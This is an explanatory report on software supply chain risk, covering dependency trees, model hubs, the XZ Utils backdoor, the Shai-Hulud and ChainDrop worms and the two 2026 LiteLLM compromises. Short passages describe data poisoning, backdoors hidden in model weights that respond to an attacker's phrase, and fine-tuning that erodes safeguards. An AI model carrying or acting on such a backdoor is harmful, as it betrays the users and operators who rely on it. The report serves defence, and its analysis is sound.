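# Risks from machine learning models and open source components in software supply chains

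## What is a software supply chain, and what do machine learning models add to it?

A software supply chain consists of the people, components, tools and services involved in making software and delivering it to users. Most programmers build applications largely from open source packages, which are bundles of code that other people wrote and published under licences that let anyone use and change them. *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), which draws on audits of 947 commercial codebases by the security company Black Duck, found open source in 98% of them and an average of 1,180 open source components per application.

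Many applications now also contain a machine learning model. A model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model's output is useful. Black Duck found that 49% of the organisations it surveyed ship open source models in their own software.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification for protecting software against tampering, defines a software supply chain as a branching graph. According to SLSA's *Terminology*, a piece of software's supply chain combines its own source code and build steps with the supply chains of everything it depends on. Anyone who uses the software is therefore affected by the practices, good and bad, of people several steps away.

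### A chatbot and its packages

Consider a customer-service chatbot that a small online shop builds for its website. The shop is imaginary; the incidents below are real.

Two developers write the program in Python and keep its source code, the human-readable text of the program, with a hosting service. They trust each other and trust the host to store exactly what they approved. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives an example of each kind of trust failing. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the code changed it to redirect funds to themselves. In the other case, an attacker broke into the server that held the source code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious changes.

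The developers' own code can be short because it relies on dependencies, the components a program needs to work. They list a handful: one to answer web requests, one to query the order database and one to run the model. Each of those has its own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, and the installer fetches them all. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) counted direct and transitive dependencies for 500 popular projects across ten package ecosystems. One typical Java project listed 8 packages and ended up with 127. The average JavaScript project declared 30.9 packages and drew in another 52.8, while the average Java project declared 5.4 and drew in another 74.9.

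The Python figures in Arafat's sample were low, at 4.2 declared and 6.1 transitive dependencies. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of 378,573 Python packages, reports averages of 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies. The transitive figures are not comparable, because the larger one counts a shared package each time it appears in a tree. To learn its own count, the shop must resolve its own dependency tree. In Black Duck's audits, 64% of open source components were transitive, so the development team had not chosen them.

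A package has at least one maintainer, a person with authority to change and release it. Tim Mackey, Black Duck's head of software supply chain risk strategy, says in Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) that the vast majority of projects have teams of fewer than five. Anyone who takes over one of those maintainers' accounts may be able to put code into the chatbot. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), a study of Python libraries that use only the language's standard library, therefore uses the number of maintainer accounts as one of its measures of exposure. Such libraries score zero on this measure, but somebody has to write and maintain the code that a dependency would have supplied.

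When the developers approve a change, the shop's build pipeline, an automated system often called CI/CD, turns the source code into a release, tests it and publishes it. The shop rents this service from a cloud company and has to trust that company's machines, its staff and every tool that runs during the build. Tampering at this stage is hard to notice because the source code is unchanged. In the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, intruders installed a program on the build platform, and the program inserted malicious behaviour during each build.

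The pipeline gets the chatbot's dependencies from a package registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The installer requests a package by name, and the registry returns a file. SLSA treats the name as the main security boundary because whoever can change which file it leads to controls what everyone else installs. Often this requires only a token, a secret string that lets a person or program act on an account, for example to publish a package. Developers can also request the wrong name. An attacker once uploaded a malicious package with a name similar to that of Browserify, a JavaScript tool.

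Installing a package can be dangerous because some packages run scripts as they install. During the 2025 PhantomRaven campaign on npm, Black Duck found packages that looked largely benign on inspection but fetched their malicious code during installation.

Each later update repeats this process. It brings fixes, but it also gives everyone upstream another opportunity to send something harmful. Only 7% of the components in Black Duck's audits were the latest version, and 41% were ten or more versions behind. Mackey says teams choose a dependency once and then neither watch for updates nor invest in its upkeep.

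The shop can check what it receives in several ways. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes, so the shop can use it to detect a swapped download. A digital signature is cryptographic evidence that the holder of a given key or identity approved exactly this file. A provenance attestation is a signed record of where, how and from which source someone built a component, and a software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. All of these concern identity and origin, so a malicious file that a maintainer published on purpose would still match its hash.

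### The model's own chain

The chatbot also needs a language model, and training one from scratch costs far more than a small shop can afford. So its developers choose an open-weight model, which is a model whose weights anyone may download, even if its training data and code aren't public.

That model was built from training data such as web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. It reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are unrelated to the secret strings of the same name described above. The company that trained the model had to trust the strangers who wrote the text and whoever collected it. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe that the scale of the data can dilute a harmful passage but also makes it infeasible to audit everything by hand. That leaves room for data poisoning, which is placing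 material in training data to make the resulting model misbehave.

Training a model corresponds roughly to building software, with data and training code as inputs and weights as the output. The engineers who run it rely on their machines, their software and one another. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. A more patient insider might try to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. Backdoors also occur in ordinary code.

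The next stage is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a task. The shop might start from a version that a hobbyist has already adapted to customer service, then train it further on the shop's own past conversations. The shop then depends on the hobbyist as well as the original developer. Fine-tuning can cause harm even without an attacker. Natanzi and Tang warn that benign fine-tuning for a specialised field can erode a model's safeguards, because the training rewards completing the task and does nothing to preserve cautious behaviour.

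The developers find their model on a model hub, a public service such as Hugging Face from which users download trained models. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, explains that hubs became popular because preparing datasets and training models is a large and complex job. Hugging Face hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. A hub distributes models as a registry distributes packages, and an attacker can abuse it in the same ways, using a stolen token or a name that imitates a well-known publisher's.

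Last, code has to turn the downloaded file back into a working model. Serialization means saving a program's data or a model to a file so that it can be loaded again. Python's built-in serialization format, pickle, can carry instructions that run during loading, so opening a model from a stranger may run code that the stranger put in the file. The download usually includes other parts, such as the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes. An attacker can alter these parts without changing the weights.

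Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. One of them, which classifies text as positive or negative, has more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 public applications on Hugging Face, and other developers had fine-tuned 24 models from it. The database flagged it for the pickle problem, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that anyone planted malicious code in it.

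At least one open source project used each of 3,757 flagged models in its code. Nguyen and his co-authors then started with 1,156 Python files, extracted the recurring ways developers used such models, and found none that included a check of the model's origin. Their method picks out frequent patterns, so it could miss a few developers who check but is unlikely to miss a common habit.

### Why a model is harder to check than a package

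Anyone who can program can read the source code of an open source package, and even without the source, a patient analyst can take a compiled program apart and work out what it does. Nobody can yet do the same with a model's weights, which is the central contrast in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from Semgrep, a vendor of code-scanning tools. The contrast overstates a little how closely packages are checked, since hardly any buyer takes 1,180 components apart, but specialists do examine a package this way when something looks wrong. For a model, the main alternative is to try it on many inputs, and those tests can all miss a backdoor that responds only to an attacker's chosen phrase. Semgrep also reports that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model, which is less reassuring than it sounds because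 so little of a model can be inspected.

A second difference is that users can often check a package by rebuilding it from source and comparing the result with the published file, but they rarely attempt this with a large model. Repeating the training would cost about as much as the original run, and small variations in the order of arithmetic on parallel hardware can produce different weights even from identical inputs. Developers also seldom publish the training data, so users usually could not rebuild even an open-weight model, just as they could not rebuild a free compiled program whose source code is private.

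Packages are not wholly transparent either. Semgrep cites a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about a doctored version of a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. Thompson's compiler inserted a backdoor into every program it compiled, including later versions of itself, and a reader would have found no sign of it in the source code. The shop's model was fine-tuned from a model that was itself fine-tuned from another, so it could likewise have inherited a hidden problem, and there are fewer ways to check a model than a package.

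Models are also harder to repair and track. A maintainer can often fix a package by changing a few lines of code, but a fault in a model has no line to change, so the maintainer may have to retrain or withdraw the model. Ordinary inventories also miss models. Black Duck warns that developers can bury one deep in an application's files without declaring it anywhere. An SBOM for AI, or AIBOM, adds models, datasets and their origins to the list of components.

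### Mistakes, tampering and loss

Some supply chain problems come from mistakes rather than attacks. In December 2025 the maintainers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, had to deal with React2Shell, a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) in the part that passes data between server and browser. An outsider could run code on the server by sending a single crafted web request, without a password. The flaw was an honest mistake in the code the maintainers meant to publish, and nobody had tampered with that code before it reached users.

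The SolarWinds attack was a case of deliberate tampering with software. SLSA calls protection against unauthorised changes "integrity". The term does not quite cover a producer who is malicious from the start, as with the supposed anti-spyware product SpySheriff. Every signature on such a product could be genuine.

A component can also become unavailable. SLSA lists this as an availability threat and cites Mimemagic, a package whose producer removed it from the registry without warning. An outage at a registry or hub has the same effect while it lasts. Components can also be abandoned, which is a slower process. In Black Duck's audits, 93% of codebases contained components with no development for more than two years, though some of those components may just be finished. If someone finds a vulnerability in a component that no one maintains, users have to fix it themselves, replace the component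 or accept the risk.

These failures require different, sometimes opposite responses. After an honest mistake, the shop should install the corrected version quickly. After tampering, the newest version may be the malicious one, so the shop should return to an older release and replace every token that the malicious code could have read. When a component has vanished or its maintainers have left, there is no new version to install.

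### How small risks add up

An illustrative calculation shows why the number of components matters. Suppose that the chatbot has 200 components, and that each has a 0.1% chance of compromise in a given year, independently of the rest. Both numbers are invented. Each component then has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year, and the chance that all 200 do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one compromise is what remains:

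1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

With 1,180 components, the average in Black Duck's audits, the same sum gives about 69%.

The assumption of independence is weak because many packages share a maintainer, and nearly all packages in one language share a registry. In September 2025, a self-spreading program named Shai-Hulud exploited these links on npm. It stole tokens from the machines of people who installed an infected package, and used them to publish infected versions of the other packages those people maintained. Its first wave compromised over 500 packages, many of them only because a linked package had been compromised first.

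Clustering of this sort can reduce the 18% chance of a compromise. If one account controls all 200 components and has a 0.1% yearly chance of being stolen, the chance of any compromise drops to 0.1%, but a theft compromises all 200 components at once. The expected number of compromised components is 0.2 a year in both cases, but with a shared account the damage comes in rare, very bad years instead of frequent small incidents.

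Applications also share components, so many organisations tend to have those bad years at the same time. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped 13,486 packages related to language models and found that the five best-connected averaged 1,207 dependents. Vulnerabilities in one such hub, the transformers library that developers use to load and run models, can reach more than 1,300 other packages directly or through intermediaries.

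## How does a trusted open source package come to carry malicious code?

An attacker can reach the many applications that share a package by getting malicious code into it or by getting people to install something else in its place. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) arranges these attacks as an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching out below. A shorter version, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), counts 117 distinct attack vectors, which 17 specialists and 134 software developers assessed. Taking over a person's account or computer appears on several branches because it is useful at almost any stage. Five routes matter most here.

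| Route | Trust that the attacker abuses | Stage of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Developers trust that a familiar-looking name leads to the familiar package | Choosing and installing |
| Public package that shadows a private one | A company trusts its installer to look in the right place | Installing |
| Stolen maintainer account | Users trust that whoever publishes under a maintainer's name is the maintainer | Changing the source code or publishing |
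| Earned trust | Other maintainers trust a contributor with a good record | Writing and releasing |
| Compromised build pipeline | Users trust whatever the project's own pipeline produces | Building and publishing |

Lookalike names often rely on typing errors, such as "dajngo" for Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python. Attackers can also register names that language models invent when they recommend packages.

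Shadowing works even when nobody mistypes a package name. Suppose the online shop with the chatbot keeps a private package called shop-orders on its own server, and its installer also searches the public registry. If an attacker publishes a public package called shop-orders with a higher version number, an installer that picks the newest version will install the attacker's. Security specialists call this dependency confusion. A company can prevent it by setting its installer to look for each private name only on the company's own server.

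An attacker with a stolen account controls the real package. On 1 June 2026, someone compromised at least 32 of Red Hat's npm packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the attack to a Red Hat employee's account on GitHub, a service that hosts source code. A change to the source code can end up in the published package, so the attacker did not need to break into npm itself.

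### XZ Utils: more than two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) starts on 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. More contributions followed, and they look harmless even in retrospect.

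In the spring of 2022, other correspondents began to complain that Collin was too slow. One, using the name Jigar Kumar, wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that health problems had limited what he could do. Another, Dennis Ens, expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the work. Many of the email addresses behind this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks somebody probably invented them to push Collin into sharing control.

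By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the source code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time. The backdoor was added on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after Jia Tan's first contribution.

Like many open source projects, XZ published each version in two forms. One was the source code in a public repository, which records every change. The other was a release archive, a single file that Linux distributions (organisations that assemble Linux into complete systems) download and build. Archives normally include some files that the repository lacks, because tools generate them for each release, so a difference between the two did not look suspicious.

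Jia Tan exploited this difference. Most of the backdoor was in the public repository, hidden in compressed sample files supposedly included for testing. Reviewers could not read these files as code, and the files did nothing by themselves. The script that activated them was only in the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, as the developer Andres Freund showed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). Collin, who posts as Larhzu (2024), confirms that the script was never in the repository and that Jia Tan created and signed both archives. A signature check would have correctly shown that the archives came from one of the project's maintainers.

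The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with systemd, which starts and supervises other programs. The systemd library used XZ's compression library, liblzma, and this brought the backdoor into OpenSSH. The holder of a secret key could then run any command on the server without logging in.

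Freund noticed the malicious code because logins on a development version of Debian were using too much processor time. He measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was also reporting problems. He first suspected Debian's copy of the package, then traced the fault to XZ itself. Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, warned the distributions privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day.

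Version 5.6.0 had been available for 34 days. It had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, and the compromised software had also shipped in Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora Linux 40. On the day Freund privately reported the problem, Jia Tan was asking Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1. Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher, delayed the beta of its next long-term release by a week to rebuild every package.

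No routine check had caught the backdoor, and in a few more weeks it could have been on a great many servers. The computer scientist Alex Stamos said that if it had gone undetected, it would have given its makers a master key to hundreds of millions of computers, but that number is probably too high. The backdoor could not work on distributions such as Arch Linux and Gentoo, which do not link OpenSSH to systemd in this way. The systemd developers had also accepted a change on 5 March that removed liblzma from the chain of dependencies. Cox thinks this change would have defeated the attack, though distributions would still have needed time to adopt it.

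In August 2025, long after the attack, the security company Binarly still found copies of the backdoor in at least 35 ready-made Linux system images on Docker Hub, a public download service. XZ may not have been the only target. In April 2024, two open source foundations reported that strangers had made similar approaches to JavaScript projects.

### Worms that steal the right to publish

Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project. A worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, can compromise hundreds of packages in a day or two because it uses trust that maintainers already have. One such worm, Shai-Hulud, spread through npm in September 2025.

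*Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, Silva's analysis for the security company Aikido, explains how a later member of the Shai-Hulud family uses stolen tokens to publish new releases. The malicious code runs during installation. If it finds a token that can publish to npm, it looks up which packages the token covers, inserts itself into each one, raises the version number and publishes the result. These releases look like ordinary updates from the right account, so other maintainers install them and have their own tokens stolen.

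Quick removal of infected packages can stop an outbreak from growing. Suppose, hypothetically, that each infected package reaches the computers of four other maintainers before anyone removes it. Half of those computers hold a usable token, and each token gives access to three packages. Each infected package then leads to 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 more, so a single infected package leads to 6, 36 and then 216 new infections in successive rounds. If faster removal cut the number of maintainers reached to a tenth, each infected package would lead to 0.6 more on average, and the outbreak would die out. Real outbreaks are less regular, since some maintainers control one package and others control dozens.

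ReversingLabs' *RL SSCS Report 2026* counts two waves of the Shai-Hulud worm in 2025. That December, npm revoked its classic long-lived tokens, which had attracted thieves because they worked until someone cancelled them. A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud still attacked packages belonging to the software company SAP in April 2026, according to The Stack, which attributes the attack to a group called Team PCP. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) notes that Mini Shai-Hulud also infected the Python package for PyTorch Lightning, a toolkit for training models.

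The larger wave began on 11 May with TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript tools for building web applications. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which a project's build pipeline proves its identity to the registry and receives a token that soon expires. This means the project doesn't have to store a long-lived token that attackers could steal.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the TanStack project's investigation into how attackers used its release pipeline to publish malicious code. On 10 May an attacker proposed an apparently harmless change to TanStack's source code. Automated checks ran on the proposal with more permissions than a stranger's code should have had, which let the attacker plant files in a cache, a store of files that the pipeline reuses to save time. When the maintainers approved unrelated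 changes the next day, the release pipeline loaded the planted files. The malicious code then obtained short-lived publishing tokens and released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, before TanStack's monitoring did. The malware had accidentally broken some of the project's tests, and TanStack says the attack could otherwise have gone undetected for far longer. Silva warns that a malicious release of this kind can carry a valid provenance attestation, because the expected pipeline built it.

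The worm quickly spread to other publishers. Silva's team listed 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages while the count was still changing. LiteLLM's *Security Update* gives more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages, while Semgrep reported over 400 packages. The count depends partly on when an analyst stopped counting and which infections they assigned to the same outbreak.

One of the Python packages was mistralai, which developers use to call Mistral AI's language models. Mistral (2026) reports that its investigation found an affected developer's device but no impact on its infrastructure. The malicious version, 2.4.6, was on PyPI for about three hours on 12 May. As soon as a program on a Linux computer imported the package, it started a hidden process that collected passwords and tokens. The code ran on import, so turning off installation scripts, a common precaution against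 such worms, would not have stopped it. Mistral's compromised npm packages were harmless by accident, because their code called a file that did not exist.

Unlike TanStack's malicious versions, this Python release had not come through the project's usual pipeline. According to GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026), the public repository had no version 2.4.6 and no record of a pipeline run that could have built it. Requiring a matching build record could therefore have protected users from the mistralai release, but not from TanStack's.

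The stolen credentials could also do damage outside the registries. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, says the TanStack attack reached it on 11 May and describes what followed as a ransom incident. The security company Mandiant investigated and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

### Reaching projects that never chose the package

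In August 2026 a worm called ChainDrop began with keyv, a small JavaScript library for storing data. The attackers compromised keyv's release pipeline, and the worm then published 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages, according to the Russian site Linux.org.ru in *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026). The most downloaded of these packages were keyv (154 million downloads a week), flat-cache (149.9 million) and file-entry-cache (147.6 million).

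The figures are close because these packages depend on one another. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript for mistakes, uses file-entry-cache, which uses flat-cache, which uses keyv. A developer who installs ESLint also gets the other three without choosing them.

A package usually accepts a range of versions of each dependency, so that fixes arrive without anyone editing the dependency list. The installer normally takes the newest version within each range, including for dependencies several steps away. A malicious release of keyv that falls within the range can therefore reach an application through ESLint, file-entry-cache and flat-cache, even if nobody has changed those packages. Their maintainers do not have to approve the release, and a developer who inspects only direct dependencies will find nothing wrong. OpenSSH's developers were in much the same position with XZ, which distributions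 had connected to OpenSSH through systemd.

Version ranges can also slow an attack. The site lists 1,703 packages that depend on keyv, but the first malicious release was version 6.0.0, and npm's usual ranges exclude a change in the first number. A project that accepted only version 5 would not have received that release automatically. Developers can go further with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every direct and transitive component. It keeps out new releases, including security fixes, until somebody updates it.

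A project can avoid this problem by not using the dependency. LiteLLM, an AI library that attackers compromised twice in 2026, was unaffected by the malicious mistralai release because it calls Mistral's service directly over the web instead of importing the package.

### How many malicious packages are there?

The security company Sonatype found 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. The data company Databricks counted about 5,400 on npm from December 2025 to October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. The figures are not directly comparable because they are for different periods and Sonatype's report covers several registries.

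Databricks also required more evidence, counting a package only if its scanner detected a malicious version and another source, such as a public advisory or a removal by the registry, supported the finding. Its figure is therefore the better guide to confirmed cases on npm, though it leaves out any malicious packages the scanner missed.

Neither total shows how many people installed malicious code. In the Databricks study, only 7% of the packages, or roughly 380, were legitimate ones that attackers had compromised, but they accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure. Packages that attackers create themselves usually reach far fewer people. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes MALFEX, a campaign of eight malicious packages published since August 2023 that were downloaded 40,000 times in total. The keyv package, with 154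 million downloads a week, is downloaded that many times in under three minutes.

Exposure figures based on monthly downloads overstate the damage, because they measure a package's normal traffic and many malicious versions are available only for minutes or hours. Databricks recorded each package's monthly downloads when it scanned the package, and the two billion installs in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) are also normal traffic. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher package count for the same worm, so the number of packages the worm infected is also uncertain.

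Monthly counts are also a poor guide to trends. They varied fifteenfold in the Databricks study, and one campaign produced 78% of August's confirmed malicious versions. When the researchers counted each campaign as one actor, the rate was steady relative to the number of packages published. A sudden rise may therefore come from one successful worm rather than from more attackers. Sonatype says states sponsor many of the campaigns it sees, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon blames a North Korean group for a recent surge.

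Compromises of legitimate packages came in waves in May, June and August 2026, with only a few a month in between. In October, version 0.5.144 of the npm package tensorlake carried a Shai-Hulud worm, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). ReversingLabs sees attackers moving from lookalike names towards attacks on the development process. The Databricks results support that view when measured by exposure, but packages that attackers created themselves still made up 93% of the total.

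Databricks also found that attackers had added or changed installation scripts in 78% of the compromised versions of legitimate packages, compared with 4% of the packages they created from scratch. A new installation script in an established package is therefore a possible warning sign and worth investigating before anyone runs it, though this check would have missed the mistralai release.

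## Why was the same AI library compromised twice in 2026?

The two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 exploited different weaknesses, but the keys it holds made it a tempting target both times. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions with a token they had stolen from LiteLLM's build pipeline. The malicious mistralai release in May did not affect LiteLLM, but on 21 October an attacker made LiteLLM's pipeline itself produce a third malicious version.

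### One gateway, many keys

Applications use commercial language models by sending requests over the internet to the companies that run them, and each company has its own request format. LiteLLM translates between these formats. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) describes two products called LiteLLM. The first is a Python library that calls more than 100 model services in the format OpenAI uses. The second is a proxy server, also called an AI gateway, which a company runs for its own teams. The gateway passes developers' requests to the chosen provider and tracks the cost.

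The gateway needs the company's keys for every provider and stores them in a database. Anyone who breaks into that server can therefore take the keys to the company's accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers. In *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, Cornelißen (2026) calls them the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. If the online shop with the chatbot used LiteLLM to switch providers when prices changed, a thief could run up bills on all its accounts at once.

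Some users have LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, meaning they didn't choose it but another package they installed requires it. SOCRadar, a security company, says this could happen with DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix, which are all tools for building or monitoring AI applications.

### March: a security scanner with too much access

Trivy is an open source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities, and many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP, which The Stack later blamed for the worm in SAP's packages, used one of Aqua's service accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 tags on trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines. A tag is a readable label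 for a particular version of the code, and anyone with sufficient permissions can point it to a different version. Pipelines that used one of the changed tags therefore received the attackers' code.

According to Future AGI, an AI company, the attackers changed Trivy over about three hours on the evening of 19 March. Four days later they hijacked 35 tags belonging to KICS, a scanner from the company Checkmarx, and the next morning they reached LiteLLM.

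Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the Trivy compromise led to the LiteLLM compromise. They name three weaknesses in the project's pipeline. It did not fix the version of Trivy it used, so it picked up the malicious one. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries for Docker images, which are ready-made packages of a program and everything it needs to run. A scanner needs to read code, not publish it, but this setup let the malicious version of Trivy take the publishing credentials as well as the code.

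The attackers used the stolen PyPI token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. They did not change the project's main source code, so a developer who read it on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM says its official Docker image was also unaffected.

The two versions differed in what set off the malicious code. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the code in 1.82.7 was in a gateway file and ran when a program imported that part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and added a file named litellm_init.pth. Python reads .pth files each time it starts. These files mainly list where to look for packages, but they can also contain commands. Once 1.82.8 was installed, starting any Python program therefore ran the malicious code, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM.

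Installing 1.82.7 as an ordinary library, without the gateway, was not reliable protection. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that the malicious code ran when a program imported any part of the package. In both versions, the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, AI providers' keys and the SSH keys that administrators use to log in to servers, then sent what it found to the attackers.

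The extra file in 1.82.8 also led to the attack's discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a developer, Callum McMahon, found that his computer had run out of memory and stopped responding. He traced the problem to the newly installed package. The malicious code started a second Python process, which read the same file as it started and launched a third, and so on. Programmers call this a fork bomb, and Snyk considers it an accident. McMahon published his findings, and the news spread through several programming forums within an hour.

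Version 1.82.7 had no such file, so the thefts might have continued for longer if the attackers had stopped at that version. Side effects also exposed the attacks on XZ and TanStack. Detected cases like these don't show how many better-written attacks remain undiscovered.

### How long the March versions were available, and who was harmed

Sources disagree about how long people could install the malicious versions. Dholakia and Jaff say PyPI quarantined them, blocking further downloads, after about 40 minutes. Red Sky Alliance, a security company, says about three hours.

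The accounts roughly agree on when the malicious versions appeared but disagree on when they were quarantined. Future AGI puts the quarantine at about 11:25 UTC, 46 minutes after the first malicious version appeared and 33 minutes after the second. An anonymous timeline, *LITELLM BACKDOOR*, puts it at 13:25, 2 hours and 46 minutes after the first. A difference of exactly two hours looks like a mistake in copying or converting a time, but the accounts do not show which time is wrong. PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, but deletion does not explain the difference, because the 40-minute figure and Red Sky Alliance's three-hour figure both measure only the time until quarantine.

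According to the same anonymous timeline, LiteLLM gets about 3.4 million downloads a day. At that average rate, people and automated systems would have downloaded it about 110,000 times in 46 minutes and about 390,000 times in 2 hours and 46 minutes. There were probably fewer malicious downloads in either case, since many installers are set to fetch a fixed older version. A company checking its own records should use the longer period, which takes little extra work and covers both possibilities.

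Even the longer period may be too short. SOCRadar reports that an analysis published in August 2026 found that the exposure began before the 40 minutes on PyPI, contrary to the original timeline. The victims also took a long time to identify. G DATA (2026), a German security company, says that exactly which companies were affected became known only when another firm, CloudSEK, published a report that month.

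The harm extended to Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train other firms' AI models. A compromised AI library can therefore expose companies that supply AI developers, as well as companies that use the developers' models.

G DATA warns that thieves may wait before using stolen credentials, so a company that saw nothing unusual in March could still be harmed later. Removing the package does not prevent this, because the attackers already have the secrets. SOCRadar advises replacing every secret that an affected machine could reach. Assured (2026) reports one specialist's view that the worst mistake is to treat the incident as "just a bad package version" when it may also have compromised a company's cloud accounts and source code.

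### What LiteLLM changed after March

Within three days, the developers had paused new releases and replaced the affected credentials and related ones. They locked the GitHub components in their pipeline to specific versions and deleted roughly 6,000 old branches, which are parallel copies of the source code that an attacker could have misused. They also brought in two outside firms, Mandiant to look for the source of the attack and Veria Labs to check the last 20 releases. Veria Labs found no sign of compromise in those releases.

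LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March from a rebuilt pipeline. The new pipeline separated stages that had previously shared an environment, so a compromised scanner could no longer reach the publishing credentials. The plan also replaced long-lived PyPI credentials with trusted publishing, the system of short-lived tokens that TanStack used, and added signatures made with the tool Cosign. LiteLLM said it was also adding provenance attestations.

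The company changed its publishing process so that an authorised engineer had to start each release and a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office had to approve it. In August the company announced that it had hired a director of security, Oliver Jensen, who was investigating the second compromise two months later.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

The October attack began with a tool that LiteLLM's developers had built for themselves. In *How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog*, Dholakia and Jaffer describe an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks on its own, that was handling roughly 30% of the company's engineering requests after three weeks. The agent needed a GitHub token because it wrote changes to LiteLLM's source code and proposed them on GitHub.

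LiteLLM published that post on 27 May 2026. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), a configuration file containing the master key to a running copy of the agent platform was added to one of the company's public repositories the same day. The developers soon noticed, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key. Overwriting a change on GitHub removes it from the normal history but not from copies that others have made. The old version may also stay reachable, and Jensen and Wang's report links to the one from this incident.

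The key still worked 136 days later. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the agent platform and took the GitHub token stored there. The token belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, so the attacker gained full control of every repository. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm their identity again before the most sensitive actions, but a token of this type bypasses that check. The developers could instead have given the agent its own account with limited rights.

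That evening the attacker added temporary branches to internal repositories, with instructions that made the build pipeline send out the secrets it could read. The stolen secrets included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. In other internal systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models.

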